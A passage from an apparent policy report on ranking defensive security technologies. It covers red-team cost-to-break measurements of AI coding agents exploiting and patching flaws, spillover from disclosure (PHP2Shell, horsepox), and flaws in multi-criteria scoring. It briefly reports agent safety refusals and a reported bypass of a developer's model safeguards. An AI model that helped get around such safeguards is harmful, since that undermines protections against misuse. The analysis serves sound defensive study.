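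| Agent | Successful exploits | Successful patches | Cost of a successful exploit ÷ cost of a successful patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% | 2.0 |
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 47.5% | 90% | 1.4 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 67.5% | 60% | 0.8 |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% | 0.7 |
| Custom agent with o3-high | 37.5% | 35% | 0.6 |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 55% | 50% | 0.2 |

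The remaining two agents fall within this range. The ratio varies more than tenfold, although the flaws are the same for every agent. With the same model, o3-high, it favors defense in Codex CLI and offense in the custom agent. Codex CLI is a coding product with tools for reading and editing files, which probably helped with patching, while the custom agent had only a command line. Codex CLI with o3-high also refused to continue 14 percent of the time on safety grounds, so its apparent advantage in defense may shrink if an attacker gets around the refusals.

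DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge measured only the defenders' costs, but on a larger scale. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' automated systems searched for and repaired flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per competition task.

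The $152 is the cost per successful submission, according to the award slides by the program's manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. A submission could be proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessment of somebody else's report, or a bundle of related findings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* instead describes the $152 as the average cost to find and patch a vulnerability. The slides put total spending on computing and AI models at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched. That is too high for a single system, since seven teams were working on the same flaws and some of the money went toward finding real ones. The cost of finding and patching a flaw is probably between the two figures, neither of which includes the salaries of the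 people who spent up to two years building the systems.

Both figures also leave out the cost of checking. In *SoK*, a study of the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the planted flaws to Claude Code as a comparison. Fifty-three of its patches passed every automatic test, but experts who reviewed them by hand rejected 20 of those. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing the flaw, and others changed what the program did. The AI cost about $120, and the review took a week of one person's time. If that week costs $3,000, the cost of each of the 33 good patches rises from less than $4 to about $95. The competition's two highest-scoring systems did better than Claude Code, but 16 and 21 percent of their patches were still wrong. If a hospital can't afford to add review to the bill it expected, some of its repairs won't work.

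### The model or the system around it

A funder who wants to know how AI changes the cost to break has to decide whether "AI" means the model alone or the whole system built around it. Riegler and colleagues built a program for finding software flaws around a very small language model. In a test, the full system found all nine planted flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the parts that people had written by hand, such as the pattern detectors and the prepared test inputs, the model triggered none of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two, so the full system's score greatly overstates what the model can do alone.

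They tested only one target and had adjusted the system on those same nine flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other software. The gap is still informative, and it isn't limited to small models. They cite another group's work in which the same model passed between 20 and 80 percent of a set of tasks, depending on the software around it.

This makes the cost to break ambiguous. The run took four minutes, but the design took months of work by people who understood software security. An attacker who can download such a system avoids almost all of that work, while one who has to build it does not. A red team should therefore report the cost to break both with and without the design work. It should also say which tools it had, because a test by a model's developer shows only what that developer got the model to do, and someone with better tools may get it to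 do more.

In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to disable two of its most capable models, reportedly after somebody found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws without any such bypass. Riegler and colleagues point out that this was a disagreement about how to measure what the bypass added to what was already available. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that gives a score of zero if public tools could do the same thing about as quickly. A defensive ranking needs the same kind of comparison, between what defenders can do with a technology and what they can do without it.

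### Testing a prototype

A red team needs at least a prototype to attack, and many grant proposals are still only ideas. Evaluators can analyze or simulate the defense instead, though a simulated attacker does only what its designer thought of. *Quantitative Evaluation of Moving Target Technology*, by Donovan, McLamb and colleagues, uses analysis and simulation alongside experiments to evaluate defenses that keep changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date.

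A funder can also set the test before anyone builds the technology. A presentation by Sanders describes such a requirement for a messaging system. The system had to keep every critical function running under sustained attack by a top-grade red team with three months to plan, and to keep 95 percent of attacks from achieving their objectives for 12 hours. A funder could write a similar condition into a grant, pay for the prototype first, and release the rest only if the prototype passes. This wouldn't help rank the ideas at the start, but it would limit how much money is wasted if the ranking is wrong.

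The red team also needs time with the defense. Schechter and Smith warn that thieves can buy any security product on the market and practice getting around it. A prototype unknown outside the laboratory has an advantage it will lose on release, so a fair test gives the team a copy in advance and lets it change its approach after each failure. Even then, the test covers only one target. If the defense works, the gang may move on to the hospital next door, in which case the first hospital gets the full benefit but the funder, who cares about both, may get none.

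### Unequal effort and different units

Suppose one red team works on a network monitor for 200 hours and breaks it, while another works on a new login system for 20 hours and fails. These results don't justify ranking the login system higher, because effort strongly affects whether a red team succeeds. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the teams ranked in almost the same order by spending on AI models as by score. Accidents also affected the scores. Two of the leading teams stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project filled up their disks, and Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that a low score can't be taken as a sign of low ability.

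The simplest remedy is to use red teams with the same budget, access and level of skill, and to report a failed attack as "not broken at $20,000" rather than as a cost. If the teams break the monitor for $15,000 but fail to break the login system with $20,000, the login system ranks higher on the evidence so far. If they break neither, the test can't rank them, and the funder needs a larger budget or another criterion.

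Even when red teams have equal budgets, their estimates may be in different units. A tool for hospitals might add $90,000 to a gang's costs, while a screening system for synthetic DNA might add six months' delay and the need for a trained biologist. There is no obvious way to convert one into the other. Sandia's *Identify Relevant Target Metrics* (2008), a set of slides on red teaming from the US national laboratory, describes attack metrics in terms of the capabilities and commitment that an attack requires. An evaluator could likewise record money, time and skill separately. Reporting each increase as a multiple would remove the units, but a tenfold rise in the cost of a break-in may stop most gangs and would hardly hinder a state agency.

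To compare technologies across fields, the evaluator has to return to expected harm and estimate how many likely attackers each added obstacle would stop and how much damage they would have done. In cybersecurity, a red team can help estimate the number of attackers stopped, because it can safely attack a copy of the real system. In biology it mostly can't, because letting a team try a real attack would be irresponsible. Laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins can measure some steps of an attack, but the rest of the estimate has to come from expert judgment.

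## When does defensive research help attackers?

A hospital can use a red team's report to repair its network, but a gang that gets the report can use it to break in. This help that defensive research or tools give attackers is called spillover to attackers. It varies a lot between projects, so leaving it out can change their ranking. If one project prevents 100 hospital shutdowns but helps gangs cause 60, and another prevents 70 but helps them cause 5, the second is better because it prevents a net 65 shutdowns, compared with 40 for the first.

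In principle, the differential defensive benefit already includes spillover to attackers. But an evaluator focused on defenders can easily forget spillover, so it is safer to estimate it separately and then subtract it.

### Who can use the knowledge?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine whether publishing a piece of research prevents more misuse than it causes. Two of these factors determine how much attackers gain.

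One factor is counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Researchers often add that another group would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude that argument and want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. This conflicts with using a baseline that includes what everyone else would do. For a single grant, the baseline is probably the better guide, as long as the funder applies it to both attackers and defenders. If another group would have informed the attackers, it would have informed the defenders too, so the grant's benefit shrinks along with its spillover. A funder writing a publication policy for all its grantees is closer to the situation Shevlane and Dafoe have in mind.

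How much defensive research helps attackers also depends on their capacity to absorb and apply it. They have to notice and understand the research, and may need further skills or equipment. They also have to turn the defensive knowledge into an attack, which is sometimes easy. The team behind Grover, an AI model that writes fake news, also built a detector for such articles. When they used it to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could do the same.

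Together, these factors mean that publication helps attackers of middling ability most. Experts may already have the knowledge, and novices can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". Its boundaries depend on what the researchers release, as an invented example with 50 gangs and one software flaw shows:

| Gangs | Would find the flaw anyway | Could use a written description | Could use finished exploit code | Extra attackers from the description | Extra attackers from the code |
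|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 expert | 80% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 competent | 10% | 50% | 100% | 9 | 18 |
| 25 novice | 0% | 4% | 60% | 1 | 15 |
| All 50 | | | | 11 | 34 |

The defenders' gain depends on the same two factors and on three more. Publication has to draw more people or money to the search for a solution, an effective solution has to exist, and it has to reach the people who need it at a reasonable cost.

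### A software flaw and a synthetic virus

For a typical software flaw, most of these factors favor publication. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. The software's maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think disclosure often improves security, at least once the maker has had time to prepare.

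Researchers synthesized horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, hoping it would be a better smallpox vaccine, with fewer harmful side effects than the existing one. Few attackers could have worked out the method alone, so publishing it potentially helped them more than news of a software flaw would, though they would still need a laboratory and considerable skill. Smallpox vaccines already existed, so defenders gained at most a better one, and protecting people with it would mean manufacturing and injecting doses. Research on some other viruses could help defenders even less. There is no vaccine for HIV, and if no vaccine or treatment is possible for a virus, knowing more about how to make it does little for defenders.

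*A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, which discusses the horsepox work, recommends weighing misuse when a project begins. It advises against rejecting every project that could be misused, because changing the design may reduce the risk and keep most of the benefit. Weighing misuse early is especially important in biology, where there may be no equivalent of a software patch to wait for before publishing.

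Flaws outside biology can also be hard to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the publishing customs of computer security, where fixes spread faster than they do for locks.

### What happens after disclosure

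In 2012 Bilge and Dumitras used records from 11 million computers to look for attacks on flaws that nobody had yet disclosed. According to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), they identified 18 such flaws. Attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterward, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

Both sides of the debate about openness can cite this result. Disclosure brought in far more attackers, but secrecy had given a few attackers most of a year to target victims who didn't know what to fix. Attack counts also don't measure how many victims there were, since many later attempts would have hit machines that were already patched.

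Later evidence on the short-term effect is mostly consistent. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites a 2006 study by Arora and colleagues, in which disclosures and patches both temporarily made attacks more frequent, and a 2015 study by Mitra and Ransbotham, in which disclosure made attacks come sooner. But publication doesn't cause every attack that follows it. Charrier and Weiner tracked 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023, and attackers were already using 97 of them before they became public.

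Publishing exploit code before a patch exists can also help attackers. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) examined 473 flaws that attackers exploited in 2019, using repair data from hundreds of organizations. Attackers were ahead of defenders for about 9 of the 15 months studied, and for 12 of 15 when exploit code was released before a patch. Early release was also associated with attacks starting 47 days sooner. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, which covers flaws from 2017 to 2020, puts the difference at 98 days.

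People who release exploit code early often argue that it pushes organizations to patch faster. Volume 7 found that flaws with early exploit code were repaired about 10 days later than others. That is fairly damaging to the argument, but the data are observational, and researchers may be more likely to publish code for flaws that are easy to exploit or hard to repair. *Responsible Exposure?*, by Kenna Security, which sponsored the study, adds that published code helps antivirus companies recognize attacks, so some of the attackers' apparent head start may only be earlier detection.

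Most disclosures give attackers very little help. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* found known attacks on only 2 percent of published flaws, though the chance was seven times higher when exploit code existed. If a project publishes many flaws, a few of them will probably account for most of the help it gives attackers.

Exploit code often ends up in security testing tools, which criminals can also use. Kenna Security's *How a Private Dust-Up Over Publicizing Exploits Became Very Public* reports that about 85 percent of exploitation volume involves flaws with published code. The share of attacks that used the published code may be lower, because some attackers write their own. An attack in October 2026 used both a private exploit and ready-made tools.

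### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a web server. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) traces the discovery to an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. Researchers at the security company Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation on August 11.

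The foundation had known about one of the flaws since an audit in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the foundation's security team couldn't agree on a repair. Every option might break other software or create new problems, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work stalled repeatedly. The August reports made it the top priority. This is good evidence that discovering and reporting a flaw can force a fix, although the report that forced this one was private.

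The secrecy lasted about ten weeks and then failed in the last few days. Rumors appeared on social media around October 19. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies circulated after the company deleted it. Another company, Chainguard, released software containing the fix a few hours early, so attackers could study it before most users could install it.

Would attackers have found the flaws anyway? OpenAI argues that AI found them before attackers did, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, before the rumors that the foundation noticed. Either word had already spread or somebody had found the flaws independently. Greig reports that OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them during audits, which suggests that anyone with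 similar models could have. (Krazit describes OpenAI and Wiz as verifying Calif's discovery, which would be weaker evidence.)

Many attacks followed, but most failed at first. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 17 internet addresses trying to exploit the flaws before they were officially published and 1,187 by the end of that week. By October 26, one laboratory's decoy servers and monitoring network had recorded more than 50,000 attempts, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of widespread success. The flaws were hard to exploit reliably, which limited how many attackers could take advantage of the news.

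*PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attacker, possibly linked to China, who located about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them down to 240 suitable targets and took full control of 25. The attacker had built a private exploit, so withholding the public exploits would not have prevented the attack. The attacker also had Claude Code, which programmers use every day, and an AI platform for offensive security testing, but it isn't clear how much either contributed.

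Shevlane and Dafoe's optimism about software depends on patches working and spreading, which happened only partly with PHP2Shell. The firewalls ran PHP 8.0.30, a version too old for the official patch. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Two weeks after the release, nearly 30 million servers still lacked the update, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) reports that researchers disclosed another flaw in November that reopened the same line of attack.

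The audits probably still did more good than harm, because the alternative was to leave a known flaw in place while AI made it easier to exploit. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the publicity also gave the PHP Foundation a chance to ask the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security. But the total damage is unknown, and Irei was still asking in December whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

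### Choosing between vaccine platforms

Researchers in biology have ordered defensive technologies by their spillover. Sandbrink and Koblentz's *Biosecurity risks associated with vaccine platform technologies* (2022) compares vaccine platforms, which are methods that developers can adapt to different diseases, by how much research on them could teach someone about engineering pathogens. The platforms include viral vectors, RNA, DNA and recombinant proteins.

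Research on viral vector vaccines is more likely to help attackers than research on RNA vaccines. Viral vector vaccines use a modified virus to carry genetic material into the body. They work less well in people who are already immune to the carrier, so researchers have engineered carriers that evade existing antibodies. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* warns that somebody could apply such insights to a dangerous virus. Most of this work uses fairly harmless virus families, but some involves relatives of smallpox. RNA vaccines avoid the problem because they don't need a viral carrier. Viral vectors and DNA had received a large share of research funding, but Sandbrink and Koblentz suggest prioritizing investment in promising RNA approaches.

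Funders can rank vaccine platforms by how much research on each would help attackers, without estimating how many deaths each might cause, because the platforms all serve roughly the same purpose. If two platforms would protect people about equally well, a funder can choose the one that would help attackers less. But if a viral vector would work much better than the other platforms against some disease, or if the alternative is an air filter, the funder needs to estimate how much the research would help attackers.

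Rules based on lists of dangerous organisms would miss most of this spillover. *Insidious Insights*, a related paper on viral vectors in gene therapy, argues that existing oversight overlooks knowledge that people can transfer from a harmless virus to a dangerous one. It also objects that the agencies applying the rules often sponsor the research. A foundation estimating the spillover from its own favorite projects would have the same conflict of interest, so it would do better to have someone else make the estimate.

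### When the defense is AI research

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 out of concern about fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students did replicate GPT-2, so the delay couldn't stop everyone, but it could still slow down people with less skill or computing power.

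Shevlane and Dafoe's main objection is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that can't be patched, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. This argument is strong for voice cloning but weaker for AI that finds software flaws, because those flaws can still be patched, though with delays.

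Keeping AI research closed also hinders defenders. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36 percent of a sample of peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology were functionally closed-source. Defenders who want to test a protection against an attack from one of these papers have to rebuild the attack first, and a malicious reader may finish rebuilding it sooner.

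Some safety research also makes AI more capable in general, which is a less obvious kind of spillover. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested how far this confuses the measurement of progress on safety. It calculated a general capability score for dozens of language models from standard tests, and found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with that score. The models it tested are now old, and a correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is useless, since a more capable model may really be safer in some respects.

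If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, most of the improvement would probably happen without a grant. If a project raises the score by making models more capable, attackers who use those models benefit too. A funder should credit a project only with improvement beyond what ordinary progress would bring, and count any general gain in capability as a benefit to both defenders and attackers.

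### Putting spillover into a score

Spillover can go into a score in the same units as the benefit:

spillover = Σ over attacker groups of (extra attackers able to use the knowledge × harm each would cause)

The first term combines whether attackers would have the knowledge anyway with whether they can apply it, as in the table of 50 gangs. The second term depends on how good the fix is and how many targets have it when attackers get the knowledge, so it changes with the release plan.

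Suppose a flaw-finding project discovers the flaw in that table, and each extra gang would shut down two hospitals if no hospital had a patch. If the project publishes the exploit code immediately, it adds 34 gangs and 68 shutdowns. Under a staged release, the project first sends out a patch and withholds the details. Four extra gangs work out the flaw from the patch and cause 8 shutdowns. Once 80 percent of hospitals have installed the patch, the project publishes everything. The other 30 gangs can attack only the unpatched fifth and cause 12 shutdowns, for a total of 20.

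The benefit also depends on the plan, because published details help other defenders find similar flaws and recognize attacks. With invented figures for the benefit, the scores might be:

| Release plan | Shutdowns prevented | Spillover | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | 60 | 68 | −8 |
| Patch first, details later | 55 | 20 | 35 |
| Patch only, no details | 35 | 8 | 27 |

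If a rival project to improve hospital backups would prevent 30 shutdowns with no spillover, the flaw-finding project ranks above it only with a staged release. (This counts a shutdown that the project helps to cause as no worse than one it fails to prevent, and some funders would give it more weight.)

Withholding the details of a software flaw doesn't keep it secret for long. In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber found a serious flaw in the website software WordPress and withheld its full account to give people a weekend to patch. Others reverse engineered the patch and published working attacks, and the company then released its account. The delay still helped anyone who updated during it.

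The plan can also fail, as it did with PHP. If a leak would be as bad as publishing everything at once, the expected benefit of the staged plan is

35 × (1 − chance of a leak) − 8 × chance of a leak

This stays above 30 only if the chance of a leak is below about 12 percent. A leak shortly before the patch would do less harm, so a somewhat higher chance could be acceptable. The funder can reduce the risk by telling fewer companies in advance, but then fewer will have the patch ready on the day.

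Staged publication works here because hospitals become safer during the delay. If no vaccine or treatment is expected for a biological finding, a three-month delay leaves people just as vulnerable, so the funder should estimate how much the finding could help attackers before paying for the experiment.

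## How far does the ranking depend on weights and scoring rules?

If a funder can express benefit and spillover in the same units, such as hospital shutdowns, it can subtract spillover from benefit and needs no weights. Comparisons across fields, such as between a flaw-finding tool and DNA screening, are harder. If nobody can estimate both benefits in lives, evaluators usually rate the projects on several criteria and combine the ratings, a method called multi-criteria scoring. The resulting order can depend as much on how they combine the ratings as on the ratings themselves.

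### Adding, multiplying and setting minimums

Suppose an evaluator rates two technologies from 0 to 10: AI that finds vulnerabilities in software, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The ratings are invented:

| | Defensive gain | Resistance to attacker reuse | Accessibility to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vulnerability finding | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| DNA synthesis screening | 6 | 8 | 5 |

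The simplest rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.5 for defensive gain, 0.3 for resistance and 0.2 for accessibility, vulnerability finding leads screening 6.6 to 6.4. If the evaluator moves 0.1 of the weight from defensive gain to resistance, screening leads 6.6 to 6.0. With accessibility fixed at 0.2, the order changes when the weight on defensive gain falls below 0.475, and few people could explain why that weight should be 0.5 rather than 0.45.

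Another rule is to multiply the ratings, which gives vulnerability finding 9 × 3 × 6 = 162 and screening 6 × 8 × 5 = 240. Multiplication penalizes low ratings heavily, so vulnerability finding's 3 for resistance lowers its score more than it would in a sum. A weighted product, which uses the weights as exponents, also puts screening ahead (6.3 to 6.0), even with the weights that favored vulnerability finding in the sum.

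A threshold rejects any project that scores below a minimum on a given criterion. Requiring at least 4 for resistance eliminates vulnerability finding, and requiring at least 6 for accessibility eliminates screening.

Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) warn that different methods often give different answers to the same problem. The choice of rule should depend on how the criteria work together. Mitchell, Phaal and Athanassopoulou (2018), in *Scoring methods for evaluating and selecting early stage technology and innovation projects*, point out that adding ratings lets a high one make up for a low one, which isn't always sensible. For example, an uninteresting opportunity doesn't improve because it is easy to pursue. They add up the opportunity and feasibility factors separately, then multiply the two totals. They also suggest thresholds for flaws that should rule a project out.

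For defensive technologies, a mixed rule makes more sense than a plain sum or product. The evaluator should multiply the defensive gain by accessibility, because a tool can't protect hospitals that can't obtain it. The evaluator should then subtract any help the tool gives attackers, because that help is a harm.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong result when the factors are related. Suppose half of all hospitals have a 10 percent chance of a break-in and the other half have a 50 percent chance. Suppose also that a break-in would cost half of them $1 million and the other half $9 million. The average chance times the average loss is $1.5 million. But the true average expected loss is $2.3 million if the hospitals most likely to be broken into also have the most to lose, and $0.7 million if they have the least to lose.

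### How a weak proposal can change the winner

Rank reversal can happen even when the weights and scoring rule stay the same. For example, an evaluator might score projects only on defensive gain and resistance, rescaling each criterion so that the worst project on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1. Vulnerability finding gets 1 for gain and 0 for resistance, while screening gets 0 for gain and 1 for resistance. With weights of 0.55 for gain and 0.45 for resistance, vulnerability finding scores 0.55 and screening scores 0.45.

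Now a third proposal arrives, with ratings of 0 for gain and 5 for resistance. It is worse than screening on both criteria, so nobody would fund it ahead of screening. But it changes the rescaled scores:

| | Gain, rescaled | Resistance, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vulnerability finding | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| DNA synthesis screening | 0.67 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Third proposal | 0 | 0.4 | 0.18 |

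Screening now leads by a wide margin, although nobody has learned anything new about it or about vulnerability finding. Before the third proposal, the 0.55 weight for defensive gain was spread over the 3 points between ratings of 6 and 9. Now it is spread over the 9 points between 0 and 9, so each point of gain counts a third as much. Each point of resistance counts the same as before, because the new rating of 5 lies between the existing ratings of 3 and 8.

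This also makes the ranking easy to manipulate. An applicant who wants money for screening could also submit the third proposal, without expecting it to win a grant.

### Belton and Gear against Saaty

The best-known dispute about rank reversal concerns Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process. Evaluators compare options in pairs under each criterion, stating how many times better one is than the other. They convert these comparisons into shares that add up to 1, then take a weighted sum of the shares. *Applying Multi-Criteria Decision-Making to the Technology Investment Decision-Making Process* (Ivan and Ille, 2021) recommends the method for choosing military communications technology, partly because newcomers can understand it quickly.

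Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that adding a copy of the best option can make it lose. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a version of the example with three equally weighted criteria:

| Option | Ratings | Score without the copy | Score with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9, 1, 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
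| C | 1, 1, 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of B | 9, 1, 9 | | 0.29 |

The copy scores as high as B on the first criterion, so adding it cuts B's share there from 9/11 to 9/20. A is strong on the second criterion, where the copy is weak, so A's share there drops only from 9/11 to 9/12.

Critics regarded rank reversal as a serious error. Dyer called the method's rankings arbitrary in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1990). Saaty and Luis Vargas had defended reversal in *The legitimacy of rank reversal* (1984), and Saaty continued to argue that no law requires people to keep their preferences in the same order when the options change. In one of his favorite examples, a woman choosing between two hats slightly prefers hat A until the shop assistant finds another just like it. She then buys hat B because she doesn't want to meet somebody wearing the same hat.

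Her choice is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the reversal that Belton and Gear found. In Saaty's numbers in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, the hats are equally rare at first, and B is six times as rare once the duplicate appears, so the comparison between A and B changes. In Belton and Gear's example, all the comparisons between A and B stay the same, and only the arithmetic changes.

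*Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) offers a useful test for whether a reversal is justified. If adding an option reverses a ranking, and withdrawing that option restores the original order, the reversal was unjustified. Suppose a diner at an unfamiliar restaurant orders steak because a bad cook is less likely to ruin it than salmon. On hearing that frogs' legs are available, the diner decides that the chef must be good and switches to salmon. This reversal is justified because the diner would still want salmon if the frogs' legs ran out, having already learned about the chef. In the funding example, withdrawing the third proposal would put vulnerability finding back in first place, so that reversal is unjustified.

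Saaty also cites an example from marketing, in which a $300 product looks expensive beside a $150 one but sells better when the shop adds a similar product for $1,000. People do behave this way, but Schoner replies that psychologists study such effects partly to help people avoid being misled. A funder has good reason to avoid them too.

Saaty is partly right about duplicates. If two groups propose the same flaw-finding tool, funding both would be wasteful. But the first grant would do as much good as if there were no duplicate, and only the second would be worth less. The evaluator can account for this by estimating what each grant adds to those already made. Lowering both scores in advance could lead the funder to choose neither.

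*The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) reviews 130 articles, 99 of them on Saaty's method, and describes the debate over rank reversal as long and unresolved. Belton and Gear proposed dividing each rating by the best one instead of by the sum. Saaty and Vargas found reversals under that rule too, and Belton and Gear answered that the weights had to change along with the list. *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified* (Kazibudzki, 2022) argues for disregarding Belton and Gear's original example because scores based on human comparisons are only estimates. This is a good reason to distrust a lead of 0.47 to 0.45, but it doesn't explain why adding a copy turns that lead into a clear defeat.

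Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, accept that users sometimes want a stable order. Their "ideal mode" keeps the order stable by comparing each new option with the best of the original ones. A funder who uses the method should probably choose this mode. Barzilai and Golany, in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*, propose multiplying scores instead of adding them. A change in the total that scores are divided by then changes every product by the same factor, so the order stays the same. This doesn't work if the evaluator gives the worst project on a criterion a 0, because its product is then 0 however well it scores on the other criteria.

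### Risk matrices and five-point scales

A risk matrix is a table that turns a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority, such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed these tables mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent. It can give the same rating to very different risks, and sometimes gives the higher rating to the smaller risk.

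Suppose "high" probability means 10 to 50 percent a year and "high" severity means a loss of $10 million to $100 million. An 11 percent chance of losing $11 million is rated high on both, with an expected loss of $1.2 million. A 49 percent chance of losing $99 million gets the same ratings, although its expected loss is 40 times as large. A 9 percent chance of losing $90 million gets only a medium rating for probability, so it ranks below the first risk, even though its expected loss is nearly seven times as large.

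Cox found that the results of a risk matrix can be worse than random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Security threats often fit that pattern, since small scams happen every day and engineered pandemics may never happen. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu explored Cox's concern with a case of tainted blood, and they still think a matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low. A matrix may be good enough for a funder to discard the obviously minor threats before comparing the rest.

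Scales from 1 to 5 have similar problems. If the evaluator halves the original ratings for vulnerability finding and screening and rounds up, vulnerability finding gets 5, 2 and 3, and screening gets 3, 4 and 3. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the totals are 3.7 and 3.3. That gap of 0.4 is equivalent to 0.8 on the original ten-point scale, where the actual gap was 0.2, so rounding made the gap four times as large.

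Adding the ratings also assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. Suppose a rating of 1 means saving 10 lives, 2 means 100, and so on, up to 100,000 for a rating of 5. A project rated 5 for one threat and 1 for another has the same total as a project rated 3 for both, but it would save 100,010 lives instead of 2,000.

### The bioterrorism risk assessment

More detailed calculations don't necessarily solve these problems. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths terrorists could be expected to cause with them. The government wanted the ranking to guide spending on defenses. At the department's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the method. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could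 support.

The department's model represented an attack as a tree with up to 17 successive stages, including the choice of target, production of the agent and possible detection. Experts estimated the probabilities for each stage, often conditional on earlier stages. For each agent, a computer generated 500 versions of the tree and combined the probability of every outcome with the number of deaths.

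The department then divided all the results by a constant, which it did not report, so that the agents' average risks added up to 1. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the committee's report, concludes that this step "damages the results irreparably" for decisions such as how to manage the risk.

Scoring agents by their share of expected deaths can mislead. If three agents account for 600, 300 and 100 expected deaths, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The shares would be the same for 6, 3 and 1 deaths, so a funder can't use them to tell whether a $50 million vaccine is worth buying. If a vaccine reduces the 600 deaths to 100, the shares become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The other two agents now look twice as dangerous, although their expected deaths haven't changed.

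The committee also objected that the model treated terrorists' choices as chance events, like earthquakes. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, argue that such a model would have led analysts to dismiss the attacks of September 11, because multiplying several small probabilities gives a tiny one. That part of their case is weaker, since the probability of any particular rare attack may be tiny. But they are right that terrorists react to defenses. If a vaccine prevents 600 expected deaths from one agent and the attackers switch to another that causes 400, the vaccine prevents only 200 deaths overall.

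The committee proposed models that calculate the attackers' best choice after they have seen the defenses. Such models would greatly improve how analysts judge a vaccine, provided the analysts know what the attackers want. A defense may then have no fixed score, because its benefit depends on what other defenses are in place.

### Overlapping criteria and complementary projects

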